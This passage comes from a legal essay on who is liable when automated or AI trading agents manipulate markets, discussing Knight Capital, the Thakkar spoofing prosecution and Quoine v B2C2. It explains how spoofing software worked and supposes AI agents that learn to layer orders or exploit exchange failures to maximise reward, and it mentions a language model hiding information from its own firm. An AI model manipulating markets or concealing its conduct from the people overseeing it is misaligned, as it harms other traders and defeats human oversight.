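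On August 1, 2012, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept trading after each customer's order was filled. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those too. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

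Knight's trades distorted prices far more than anything described in the Athena analyst's email. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading volume. Yet nobody at Knight meant to mislead other traders, so the SEC had no basis for alleging intentional fraud. It relied mainly on the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which requires brokers with direct market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first under that rule.

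To establish a violation, the SEC had to show what was wrong with Knight's controls, and it found several faults. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and engineers had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. The chief executive's annual certification also broke the rule. The chief executive had not noticed that it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, when it should have stated that the controls did comply.

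The SEC nevertheless called the violations willful. In this context, a violation is willful if those responsible knew what they were doing, even if they did not know they were breaking a rule.

| | Athena | Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Main charge | Fraud, under section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Inadequate controls, under Rule 15c3-5 |
| State of mind the SEC had to prove | Scienter | None |
| What the software did | What its designers wanted | What nobody wanted |
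| Main evidence | Emails about moving prices | Missing checks and procedures |
| Civil penalty | $1 million | $12 million |

Knight did not intend any harm, but it paid twelve times as much as Athena. The comparison is a little unfair, since Knight was a far larger firm and its fault did far more damage. But it shows that a regulator can obtain a substantial penalty over an automated system without proving intent, if the firm has a duty to control the system.

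### Whose state of mind belongs to the firm

A company can act only through people, so the law generally treats employees' acts and states of mind as the company's when they act on its behalf and within the scope of their jobs. This rule was easy to apply to Athena, which had scienter because its managers and chief technology officer knew that Gravy moved prices and wanted it to. Themis Trading's *Athena* (2014), a broker's commentary on the case, criticised the SEC for charging only the firm and not naming the staff.

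Attribution can give a firm only a state of mind that one of its employees had. If the SEC had accused Knight of manipulation, it would not have found an employee who wanted to create false prices or knowingly risked creating them. The technician overlooked a server, and the engineers were trying to stop the orders.

Liability is harder to determine when several employees each know only some of the facts. Suppose an engineer knows that an agent cancels its large offers whenever its small bid trades, while a compliance officer knows that such a pattern would be illegal but has never seen this agent's orders. Some courts have combined what different employees knew, but they have been much more reluctant to find guilty intent when no single employee had it.

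Peterson and Nolette (2025), two lawyers from the firm Wiley Rein, apply this to AI in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. They imagine a small trading startup that lets an agent trade when its human traders are unavailable. The startup trains the agent to maximise returns and instructs it to obey securities law. The training material accidentally includes a version of the US Code from before Congress banned spoofing in 2010, so the agent concludes that spoofing is legal and spoofs extensively.

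Peterson and Nolette argue that prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone. The employees were at worst negligent, which is not enough for this crime. Punishing them for the agent's conduct without any personal blame would probably violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. The startup would not be much easier to convict, because corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a federal appeals court they quote. A court might treat the agent as if it were an employee and attribute its intent to the firm, but Peterson and Nolette doubt that this would help, since the agent's reasoning may be too opaque for anyone to establish what it intended.

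The startup escapes liability because none of its staff knew what the agent was doing with its orders. The outdated statute matters little to the argument. Ignorance of the law is rarely a defence, so a human trader who had studied an old copy of the statute could still be guilty of spoofing.

For the near future, Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors and agencies to turn to civil law, where they think that a failure to train or restrain an agent could count as negligence. That is a weaker fallback in market abuse than in their other example, a hospital whose agent overbills the government. Section 10(b) requires scienter in civil cases too, the spoofing ban requires intent whoever enforces it, and section 17(a)(3), where negligence is enough, covers only offers and sales. In the longer term, they expect legal and social ideas of a guilty mind to adapt as AI agents become common. Legislatures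 might act sooner, in their view, by lowering the required state of mind for some crimes or removing it altogether. (Senators introduced a bill on AI in finance, the FAIRR Act, in December 2023, but it lapsed.)

### When the firm has seen the pattern

The startup's position would change once an employee looked closely at the trading. Someone who has watched an agent place and cancel large orders opposite its small ones all week, and who understands the effect on other traders, knows that the orders are likely to mislead them. If this employee could stop the agent but lets it run, the employee is arguably reckless, and that recklessness can be attributed to the firm. On this view, the gap that Peterson and Nolette describe closes in many civil cases once someone reads and understands the log.

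This is a good reply, but the two SEC orders give it only limited support. Athena kept trading after Nasdaq's warning, but its managers already intended to move prices, so the warning only added to the evidence against them. Knight is closer to the problem because it received its 97 emails in time to prevent the disaster. But staff did not generally read such messages, and the SEC treated the emails as a missed opportunity and a sign of poor procedures, without suggesting that Knight knew what was about to happen.

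FINRA took a similar view of a firm that had switched off part of its surveillance for manipulative trading. When the firm switched it back on, the system produced more than 10,000 alerts that nobody reviewed. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* reports that FINRA charged the firm with unreasonable supervision. An unread alert is therefore poor evidence of recklessness, unless the firm left it unread because it suspected what it would find. Courts can treat such deliberate avoidance as knowledge.

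Even an alert that someone has read may not be enough to show recklessness. Surveillance software also flags lawful market makers, and a firm that promptly investigates one ambiguous alert is hardly making an extreme departure from ordinary care. Ten alerts about the same agent, or an engineer's memo describing what the large orders achieve, would be much harder to explain. An agent can also hide information from its own firm, as a language model did in the Apollo Research experiment described below.

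Some firms will respond to a warning too narrowly. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate quotes. The SEC later criticised Knight for fixing that fault without checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A narrow fix could be even riskier with a learned agent. If a firm blocks one pattern of false orders but leaves the reward unchanged, further training may lead the agent to a slightly different pattern that earns almost as much. A firm that released the agent again without testing for this would have a weak claim to have acted on the warning.

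Even with better evidence, the reply does not cover orders that the agent placed before anyone understood them, and it establishes only recklessness, which is not enough to violate the spoofing ban. Taken alone, it would also reward firms for not examining their agents' trading, since a firm that never does so never acquires the guilty knowledge. Supervision duties help with this last problem because they make the failure to examine the trading a violation in itself.

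### Duties that apply without scienter

Three US duties matter most for automated trading.

| Duty | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Market Access Rule (15c3-5) | Brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system | Automatic limits on orders, controls designed to secure compliance with trading rules, regular reviews and an annual certification by the chief executive |
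| FINRA Rule 3110 | FINRA's member firms | A supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules |
| CFTC Regulation 166.3 | Firms and people registered with the CFTC, except junior staff with no supervisory role | Diligent supervision of how staff and agents handle accounts and carry on the registered business |

An alternative trading system is a private venue that matches buyers and sellers much as an exchange does. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) extends the first duty to brokers that let customers trade through their connection, so a broker must control a customer's agent as well as its own. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA also expects firms to review their trading for potentially manipulative patterns.

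A firm's duty to supervise under the CFTC's regulation is separate from the rules against manipulation, so the agency can charge a firm with poor supervision without proving that anybody spoofed. The word "agents" in that regulation means people or companies acting for the firm, and applying it to software would be a stretch. The CFTC could instead look at how well the firm supervised the employees who ran the software.

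All three are closer to negligence than to strict liability, so a firm whose sensible controls fail has not necessarily broken any of them. The sanctions are civil or disciplinary. Besides its fine, Knight received a censure and a cease-and-desist order, and it had to pay an independent consultant to review its systems. Regulators can also suspend firms or individuals, or bar them from the industry.

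Most recent cases are much smaller than Knight's. In 2026 Nasdaq Texas, an exchange, fined TD Securities (USA) $85,000 under the Market Access Rule for sending it orders without adequate automatic checks for errors, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes what appears to be the same settlement, without naming the firm. In that account, one check stopped an order only if it exceeded 500 percent of the stock's average daily volume, a threshold the firm later cut to 30 percent. In 2023 the firm's predecessor had told four regulators that it had fixed such faults or was fixing them, but it had not done so.

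Another Nasdaq case seems similar to Knight's, on a smaller scale. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a firm whose software wrongly labelled one of its algorithmic strategies as internal, so the strategy's orders skipped a size check. In January 2023 an order to sell 140,000 shares went through, and the price fell from 13 cents to 0.02 cents in under a minute. The order was worth about $18,000 at the opening price, and the firm paid a $70,000 fine.

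Limits on size and price would have done little to stop the layering in the worked example, where each false order was for 3,000 shares at a price within a few cents of the market. To catch a manipulative agent, a firm needs surveillance and supervision that look for patterns across many orders. In the closest recent case, FINRA fined an alternative trading system $550,000 for weak monitoring of manipulative orders. The venue began to introduce automated monitoring for spoofing and layering only in November 2025, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Alternative Trading System for AML and Supervision Failures*.

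Many trading firms fall outside some or all of these duties. Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* reproduces the SEC's definition of market access, which depends mainly on being a member of an exchange or a subscriber to an alternative trading system. A hedge fund or family office that trades through a broker usually has no such access, so the rule binds the broker instead. Athena was probably in this position, since the SEC brought its case partly under the law on investment advisers. Themis Trading also asked at the time whether Athena's clearing broker had been watching for fraud. But a broker sees only the orders that pass through it, as Mingran Wang's case showed.

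Registered investment advisers have compliance duties under other rules. A firm that trades futures only with its own money often does not have to register with the CFTC, and if it is not registered, Regulation 166.3 does not apply to it. In 2015 the CFTC proposed registering many such firms and regulating their algorithms, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020. A private user who runs a trading agent through a brokerage account has none of the three duties.

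FINRA requires employees of member firms to register if they design or significantly modify an algorithmic trading strategy. But an independent developer who sells the same strategy to a trading firm generally has no duty to register or to supervise how the firm uses it.

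## United States v. Thakkar: when a developer is liable

A developer with no duty to supervise its customers can still be liable for helping one of them break the law. In January 2018 the US Department of Justice and the CFTC both brought cases on this basis against Jitesh Thakkar, the founder of Edge Financial Technologies, a small Chicago company that wrote trading software. Thakkar had not placed any of the orders. According to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), the department had never before prosecuted anyone except a trader for a spoofing-based crime. (The programmer who testified against Coscia faced no charges.)

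Thakkar's customer was Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in West London who first contacted him in 2011. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in November 2016. US authorities had linked his trading to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes.

### What the software did

Sarao traded E-mini S&P 500 futures, which follow the main index of large US companies, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Coscia had protected his large orders by cancelling them within a fraction of a second. Sarao wanted his to stay in the order book much longer, so he needed another way to stop other traders from filling them.

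A trader could reduce an E-mini order without losing its place in the queue at that price, but increasing it by even one contract sent it to the back, where it was least likely to be filled. Edge's "Back-of-Book" function exploited this rule. If Sarao had bid for 300 contracts, for example, the software cut his bid to 299 when someone else placed an order for more than 10 contracts at the same price. When another such order arrived, the software raised the bid to 300 again, and the exchange moved it behind all the others. If anyone filled part of his order anyway, the software cancelled the rest.

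The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) describes one of these orders. On February 22, 2013, Sarao bid for 722 contracts at 1,504.00, then the third-best bid price. The order stayed open and unfilled for nearly two minutes, while the software switched its size between 722 and 723 contracts 25 times. During that time, Sarao sold 376 contracts at 1,504.50. By the time he cancelled the order, 1,504.00 was the best bid price, and his order made up almost 40 percent of the contracts bid for at that price.

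The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) alleges that Sarao placed more than 1,000 orders with the function between January 2012 and October 2013. It also alleges that he made over $1 million in profit and that other traders lost over $10 million.

### What Sarao told Thakkar

Sarao explained the function in an October 2011 email. An earlier version had changed his order by one contract every time a new order arrived, which "started to look a little strange", so he wanted the software to react only to larger orders. In November he added that it should delete his order at the first fill, whether that was for one contract or 100. Thakkar sent back a written description of both features.

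Thakkar also drafted the contract, dated January 2012, which set a price of $24,200 and let Edge resell the code. In it, he wrote that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on the orders in question, meaning Sarao did not want anyone to fill them. That October, Sarao complained that other traders were filling his orders and the software was not cancelling them. Thakkar tested the feature himself and could not reproduce the fault.

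In the messages quoted in the charges, the two men never mention spoofing. To show that Thakkar knew what spoofing was, the government cited his membership of a CFTC advisory subcommittee on high-frequency trading. He joined in March 2012, after delivering the first version of the software but before the trades named in the spoofing charges. He kept supplying updates until 2015.

### The trial and the civil case

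Thakkar went on trial in April 2019 on one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. Each spoofing count concerned a single large sell order that Sarao had placed in early 2013, and prosecutors argued that Thakkar had aided and abetted it.

Sarao testified for the government but also helped the defence. He was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the software was for. But he conceded that the two had never agreed to spoof the market and that he had not thought they were colluding. Sarao alone had decided when to place and cancel orders. After the prosecution presented its case, Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because there was too little evidence of an agreement.

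Gettleman let the jury consider the other two counts, although he called the government's case "thin", according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*. He had refused to give the jurors a willful-blindness instruction, which would have made it easier to convict someone who had avoided learning the truth.

Thakkar's lawyers argued that the software had lawful uses. A trader could use it to fill as much of an order as possible and cancel the rest, on exchanges that did not offer that type of order. They compared Thakkar to a cellphone salesman whose customer uses the phone in a drug deal. The comparison is not very convincing, because a phone salesman does not build each phone to the customer's specification. The lawful use also explains only why the software cancelled partly filled orders, not why someone who wanted to trade would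 keep giving up a place in the queue. The lawyers had a stronger argument in the fact that Thakkar received a fixed fee and no share of Sarao's profits.

The jury deadlocked ten to two for acquittal, and Gettleman declared a mistrial on April 9. Two weeks later the government asked him to dismiss the remaining charges, and he did, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports.

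The CFTC then revived its civil case, in which it had to show only that its allegations were more likely true than not, and settled the following year. *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* (Rosen, 2020) reports that the agency agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar permanently, while Edge agreed to give up its $24,200 fee and pay a penalty of $48,400. Edge also accepted a two-year ban on programming for futures traders.

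The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) records the settlement with Edge and includes a finding that Edge knew Sarao planned to spoof. Edge neither admitted nor denied this, and the findings do not bind anyone outside the settlement, so the order is a weak precedent. The order refers to what "Edge employees" saw and heard, where the CFTC's complaint had named Thakkar, so the court did not trace Edge's guilty knowledge to any named person.

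### Legal routes to a developer

US law offers several ways to hold a developer responsible for a customer's market abuse.

| Route | Who can use it | What the developer must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Prosecutors | The developer knowingly agreed to commit the offence |
| Criminal aiding and abetting | Prosecutors | The developer knew of the planned offence in advance and meant to help it succeed |
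| Commodity Exchange Act, section 13(a) | The CFTC; private traders have a matching right to sue | The developer knew the customer intended to break the Act and meant to further the violation |
| Exchange Act, section 20(e) | The SEC | The developer gave substantial assistance knowingly or recklessly |
| Exchange Act, section 20(a) | The SEC and private investors | No particular state of mind, but a developer who controlled the violator can plead good faith if it did not induce the violation |

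In Rosemond v. United States, a 2014 case about a drug deal involving a gun, the Supreme Court held that a person who aids and abets a crime must know all its circumstances early enough to walk away. Hartman uses this strict criminal test in *Will "Aiding and Abetting" Claims Extend the Net of Spoofing Liability?* During the trial, Perkins Coie had described a looser test, under which it was enough that Thakkar had "reason to know" of the spoofing. Hartman's account is more reliable because it follows the Supreme Court's wording and the Seventh Circuit's standard jury instruction.

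Hartman also cites Braman v. The CME Group, in which traders accused exchanges of aiding spoofers. The exchanges were not liable because the traders alleged only that the exchanges knew about high-frequency trading, which is lawful in itself. The same reasoning would protect a developer who knows that some customers misuse trading software but doesn't know that a particular customer plans to misuse it.

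The SEC has an easier task because Congress gave it the power to sue aiders and abettors in 1995 and extended that power to reckless assistance in 2010, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Hartman reports Sarao's testimony that Thakkar should have "put two and two together". In a futures case, that was weak evidence of knowledge. If Sarao had been spoofing shares, it would have borne directly on whether the danger was too obvious to miss. A developer's risk of liability therefore depends partly on what the customer trades, which has little to do with how blameworthy the developer is.

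Control-person liability under section 20(a) applies to someone who controls a "person" who is liable. Many developers can update an agent or switch it off, but controlling a program is different from controlling the firm that uses it. The commodities statute has a similar rule in section 13(b), which is harder for the regulator to use because, under the U.S. Code's *Responsibility as principal; minor violations* (2024), the CFTC must itself prove that the controlling person lacked good faith or knowingly induced the violation.

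Private investors who lose money on manipulated shares cannot sue a developer for aiding and abetting under section 10(b). The U.S. Supreme Court established this rule in *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), which concerned bonds issued by a public building authority in Colorado. Central Bank, which looked after the bondholders' interests, had doubts about an appraisal of the land behind the bonds but delayed an independent review. The authority defaulted before the review was finished, and investors who had bought $2.1 million of the bonds sued the bank for aiding a fraud. The Court held, by five votes to four, that section 10(b) did not allow such a suit. The majority reasoned that the section prohibits making a misleading statement or committing a manipulative act but does not mention helping someone else do so, and that Congress had expressly provided for aiding and abetting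 in other statutes.

The Commodity Exchange Act lets a futures trader who loses money to a manipulative scheme sue anyone who willfully aided it (U.S. Code, *Private rights of action*, 2024).

An investor might instead argue that the developer violated section 10(b) directly. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) made that harder when the deception is a false statement. An investment adviser had helped to prepare allegedly misleading prospectuses for the Janus mutual funds. The Court held that the adviser had not made the statements in them, because only the issuing fund had "ultimate authority" over their content and release (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Janus Capital Group Inc. v. First Derivative Traders*, 2011). Spoofing deceives through orders, so the ruling does not directly apply to it, but it would matter if a trading agent also published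 false news about a company.

### Three kinds of developer

A developer who writes a spoofing function at a customer's request is in Thakkar's position. The customer intends to spoof, so there is a violation to assist, and the dispute is about the developer's state of mind. A developer who knows that the customer plans to cancel every large order knows the essential fact about spoofing, even without having heard the word. Thakkar's contract comes close to recording that knowledge. It was probably harder to prove that he wanted the scheme to succeed, because he earned the same fee whether or not Sarao made money. A developer who shared the trading profits would be much easier to convict, and the profit-sharing might also help prove a conspiracy.

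A developer might sell a trading firm an agent that learns to maximise profit, without either of them agreeing to anything unlawful. If the agent learns to layer its orders and nobody at the firm notices, there is probably no violation for the developer to have assisted. If the firm finds out and lets the agent continue, the developer's liability depends on what it knows and does next. An engineer who studied the order logs and then retrained the agent to layer more profitably would be giving substantial assistance.

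The case is harder when a developer sees the agent layering in tests and sells it without telling the firm. Because the firm is innocent, the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting do not apply, so the developer's silence helps it avoid liability. Two less familiar provisions might still apply to the developer. Section 13(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act also covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a violation if that person did it directly. Section 20(b) of the Exchange Act forbids doing through another person what it would be unlawful to do oneself. Both seem to fit a developer who uses an unwitting customer, but the government would still have to prove the developer's own state of mind, and a developer who cared only about the sale could reply that it never wanted the false orders.

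The cellphone comparison works better for a company that offers a general language model, which one of its many customers connects to a brokerage account. The company did not build the model for trading and may not know that the customer trades. If the customer typed out a plan to push up a share price and the model carried it out, the plan would be on the company's servers, but perhaps no employee would have read it. If monitoring software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company left the account open, the SEC could argue that the company's assistance was reckless from then on.

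Suppose the model also posts false news about the company whose shares the customer holds. Under the Janus decision, the customer looks like the maker of the statement and the developer like the adviser who helped draft it. But if the customer never saw the post and did not know the model could publish, it is unclear who had ultimate authority over the post.

### Whether developers should be liable

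Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against developer liability in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review. He was responding to the FAIRR Act, which would have made AI providers liable for users' violations unless they took reasonable steps to prevent them. Solowey argues that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, and that a trading firm with a compliance team is better placed to do that than the developer of a general model. He thinks even a private user is better placed, because the user can pay for legal advice about one specific activity, while the developer would have to guard against every possible violation.

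Solowey accepts that making developers liable would be simpler to administer. But he expects regulators and investors to pursue the AI company whenever they could, because it would usually be richer and better known than the user. He thinks the people directly responsible would often escape paying as a result. He also objects that the bill would attribute a guilty state of mind to developers who did not have one.

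The argument for holding the developer liable is that only the developer can test and change the model. A customer who rents a language model cannot inspect its training data or retrain it. Legal advice also helps little if the customer has asked only for profit, because a lawyer cannot say whether an agent's strategy is lawful before anyone knows what it is. Solowey's argument works best when the user asks for something illegal.

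His cost comparison is also incomplete, because it sets one user's legal bill against the developer's whole compliance programme. If, hypothetically, 10,000 users each spent $500 on legal advice, they would spend $5 million in total. A $1 million testing programme that removed the problem from the model would be cheaper.

Even if developers ought to pay, victims of manipulation might find it hard to sue them under the law of defective products. Solowey notes that in most of the US this law covers physical injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses. Herbosch (2025) is more optimistic in *Liability for AI Agents*. He thinks tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, can handle AI agents with some adjustments, and he proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would suit an agent that learned to layer in a simulated market where, unrealistically,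 nobody ever accepted its false offers. But its victims would have lost only money, so Solowey's objection would still apply.

Prosecuting developers could also discourage useful work. WatersTechnology's *The Jitesh Thakkar Case* predicted that such cases would have a chilling effect on financial software developers. Thakkar's experience makes this plausible. He spent more than two and a half years defending himself over a $24,200 job, and by the end Edge was preparing to wind down. If a rule required developers to run specified tests, they would at least know in advance what they had to do.

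A trading firm that buys a learning agent outright can run it in a simulated market, limit its cancellations and alter its reward. If the firm keeps training the agent on its own trades, the developer's original tests soon go out of date. The claim that only the developer can test and change the model is therefore too broad for such agents. It is much stronger for a rented language model, whose developer is the least exposed of the three under present law. Even that developer cannot see the customer's other brokerage accounts or, in many cases, the order book. It could test whether the model tends to layer orders, but often could not tell whether a particular cancellation was part of a scheme.

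## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other

The charges against Thakkar depended on what a programmer knew about a customer's plans. In Quoine v B2C2, a Singapore dispute over cryptocurrency trades, nobody had planned anything unlawful, but the judges also had to examine a programmer's state of mind because two programs had made the trades with no person watching. This was a contract case, not a market abuse case, and no regulator or prosecutor took part. The judges had to decide only whether the trades should stand. Their rulings do not bind courts in the US or Europe, but they directly address whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other, a point on which the trial judge could find no earlier authority.

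### The fault and the trades

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, responsible for about 98 percent of the market-making trades. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program, so the program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have warned staff was switched off. Over the next six days, the remaining orders in the book ran out.

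B2C2, an English firm, was another market maker on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, one of its founders, had written nearly all of its software, which set prices by reading the 20 best orders in the order book. For when the book had too few orders, Boonen had programmed a fallback, known as the deep price, at which the software would offer ether for 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

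Because the order book was thin on the night of April 19, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from the exchange could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, and B2C2's offers were soon the cheapest left. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the 12 or so bitcoin it would have received at the market rate. The software had committed one of the customers, Pulsar Trading Capital, to paying about 3,000 bitcoin, though Pulsar owned only about 13.5.

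Boonen found the trades the next morning and sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in the exchange's terms that made a filled order "irreversible".

B2C2 won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). Judge Simon Thorley listed seven precautions that would probably have spared Quoine any liability. For example, Quoine could have written a right to reverse abnormal trades into its terms, as other exchanges had done and as Quoine itself did that September, or stopped trading automatically when the order book was empty. Quoine appealed, and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the finding of breach of contract by four votes to one in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

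### The majority's test

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing about it. If the other party did not know but should have known, a court can set the contract aside under the more flexible rules of equity, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

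Quoine argued that its customers believed they were buying at close to the market price, and that B2C2 knew nobody would pay 10 bitcoin except by mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. If the doctrine required a person to notice the mistake at that moment, it would not apply to anyone who traded through a program.

Quoine suggested imagining that the parties had met on the floor of an exchange and asking what they would have known and agreed there. Both courts rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had not reserved a right to check the terms first. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, looked instead at the programmer's knowledge. On this approach, B2C2 would have had the guilty knowledge in either of two situations:

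- Boonen wrote the program when he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and he meant to take advantage of that.
- Boonen, or whoever was running the program, learned of such a mistake before the trades and let the program continue in order to profit from it.

Neither applied. Thorley had found that Boonen's main reasons for the deep price were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had reduced the price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. He also did not know that the Quoter Program had failed, and his email showed only what he realised after the trades.

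The majority also rejected the defence because the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. The software had placed orders to buy at the best available price, and it had bought at that price. The customers had instead wrongly assumed that Quoine's systems would work.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. He thought the contract should not bind the parties if any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Boonen's email showed that he had recognised this.

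Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy, because it required Boonen to have foreseen this particular breakdown or to have believed that any possible trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. Computers, Mance wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. Quoine's carelessness did not much trouble him, because the same question would have arisen with nobody at fault if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter Program.

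Mance reached the fairer result on these facts, since B2C2 would have given up only a windfall it had never expected. The majority's approach offers more certainty. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. B2C2 did not argue that this ruled out a reversal, but it shows how quickly programs can build further trades on a mistaken one. Mance's test is also easy to apply here because the price was 250 times the market price, but it would be much harder to apply at 1.2 times.

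The dissenting judge's approach would not transfer well to US fraud law. It attributes to B2C2 the knowledge that a person would have had if one had been watching. That may be acceptable when the consequence is returning a windfall, but scienter has to be a state of mind that somebody actually had. The majority's test is closer to scienter in this respect, and it resembles the reasoning in Coscia's case, where the court looked to the program's earlier design to find the intent behind each order.

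### Why it mattered that the program was deterministic

The courts could treat Boonen's knowledge as decisive because B2C2's software was deterministic. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained that such a program always produces the same output from the same input and cannot develop its own responses to new conditions. Thorley compared it to a kitchen blender. A cook intends to blend something when switching on the blender, but trading software acts long after the last human decision. Thorley therefore looked back to the person who had decided how the software would behave.

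Those two features usually go together in software that a person writes line by line, but a trained agent can have one without the other. If a developer stops an agent's training and removes any random choice from its decisions, the agent will always produce the same output from the same input, although nobody chose that output. By contrast, a program that picks at random from three prices is not deterministic, yet its programmer knows all three. The court's reasoning depends on a programmer having chosen the response, so proving that a neural network is mathematically deterministic would not be enough to bring it within the test.

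The Singapore International Commercial Court did not decide how the law should treat more advanced systems. Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". He quoted Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court judge, who wrote in a patent case that courts are used to identifying the governing mind of a corporation and would no doubt manage to do the same for robots. Quoine had also argued that a trading program should count as its owner's legal agent, as an employee can. Thorley declined to express a view on the precise legal relationship between computers and the people who control or program them.

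### A learning agent in B2C2's place

Suppose B2C2 had trained an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulated market and rewarded it only for profit. The order book in that market occasionally empties, and a forced buyer then pays whatever price is left. The agent learns to keep an offer at 10 bitcoin in the book because the offer costs nothing and, on rare occasions, earns a very large profit.

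The majority's test could still work if a person knew enough. An engineer might have added exchange failures to the simulation so that the agent would learn to exploit them, which is close to Boonen designing the deep price for that purpose. Or the engineer might have noticed the offer in the logs, realised that only a malfunctioning system would accept it, and left the agent running for the profit.

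If nobody examined what the agent had learned, the test is no longer useful. Boonen had at least typed the number 10, whereas this engineer chose a reward and a simulated market and never thought about the offer. Quoine could argue that a competent engineer would have discovered it, but that argument is available only in equity, which also requires unconscionable conduct. An earlier Singapore decision tied such conduct to facts the party actually knew, so the trades would probably stand. Under Mance's test, how the agent came to make the offer would not matter, because the trades were plainly the result of a breakdown.

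The majority's approach would also be difficult to apply if B2C2 used an agent that kept learning after deployment. The majority considered knowledge from the time of programming up to the contract, which would include what the staff monitoring the agent knew. But training might change the agent's behaviour thousands of times in that period without anyone making a decision. It would also be unclear who the programmer was if one person had set the reward, another had built the simulation and a third had approved the agent for use. It is doubtful that a court could combine their knowledge, as with employees who each know part of the facts.

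An agent built on a language model might write, just before selling, that the exchange seemed to have broken down and that the buyer was probably a faulty program. That note would accurately describe the mistake before the trade, but under the majority's test the court would look to the knowledge of the programmer, who knew nothing about the mistake. If a court accepted Quoine's argument about legal agents, it could attribute the agent's knowledge to B2C2 as it would an employee's. Doing the same in a US prosecution would be a much bigger step, because it would attribute to a firm a criminal intent that no human had.

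### Whether a program can be deceived

A defendant accused of fraud might argue that no person was deceived if the other party to the trade was also a program. Coscia's fraud convictions stood even though he meant his large orders to trigger reactions from other firms' algorithms. That result makes sense, because those firms had designed their algorithms to treat the order book as evidence of supply and demand. False orders defeated the firms' purposes, just as they would have misled a person reading the same order book.

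Norway's Supreme Court reached a different result in 2012, when it acquitted two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, of market manipulation. They had noticed that an algorithm run by the broker Timber Hill raised its prices by the same amount after every purchase, however small. Suppose the algorithm bids 10.00, offers at 10.02, and raises both prices by 0.02 each time someone buys. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 10.02 and then makes five purchases of 10 shares each. The bid is now 10.12, and the trader sells all 1,050 shares back to the algorithm for a profit of 102.

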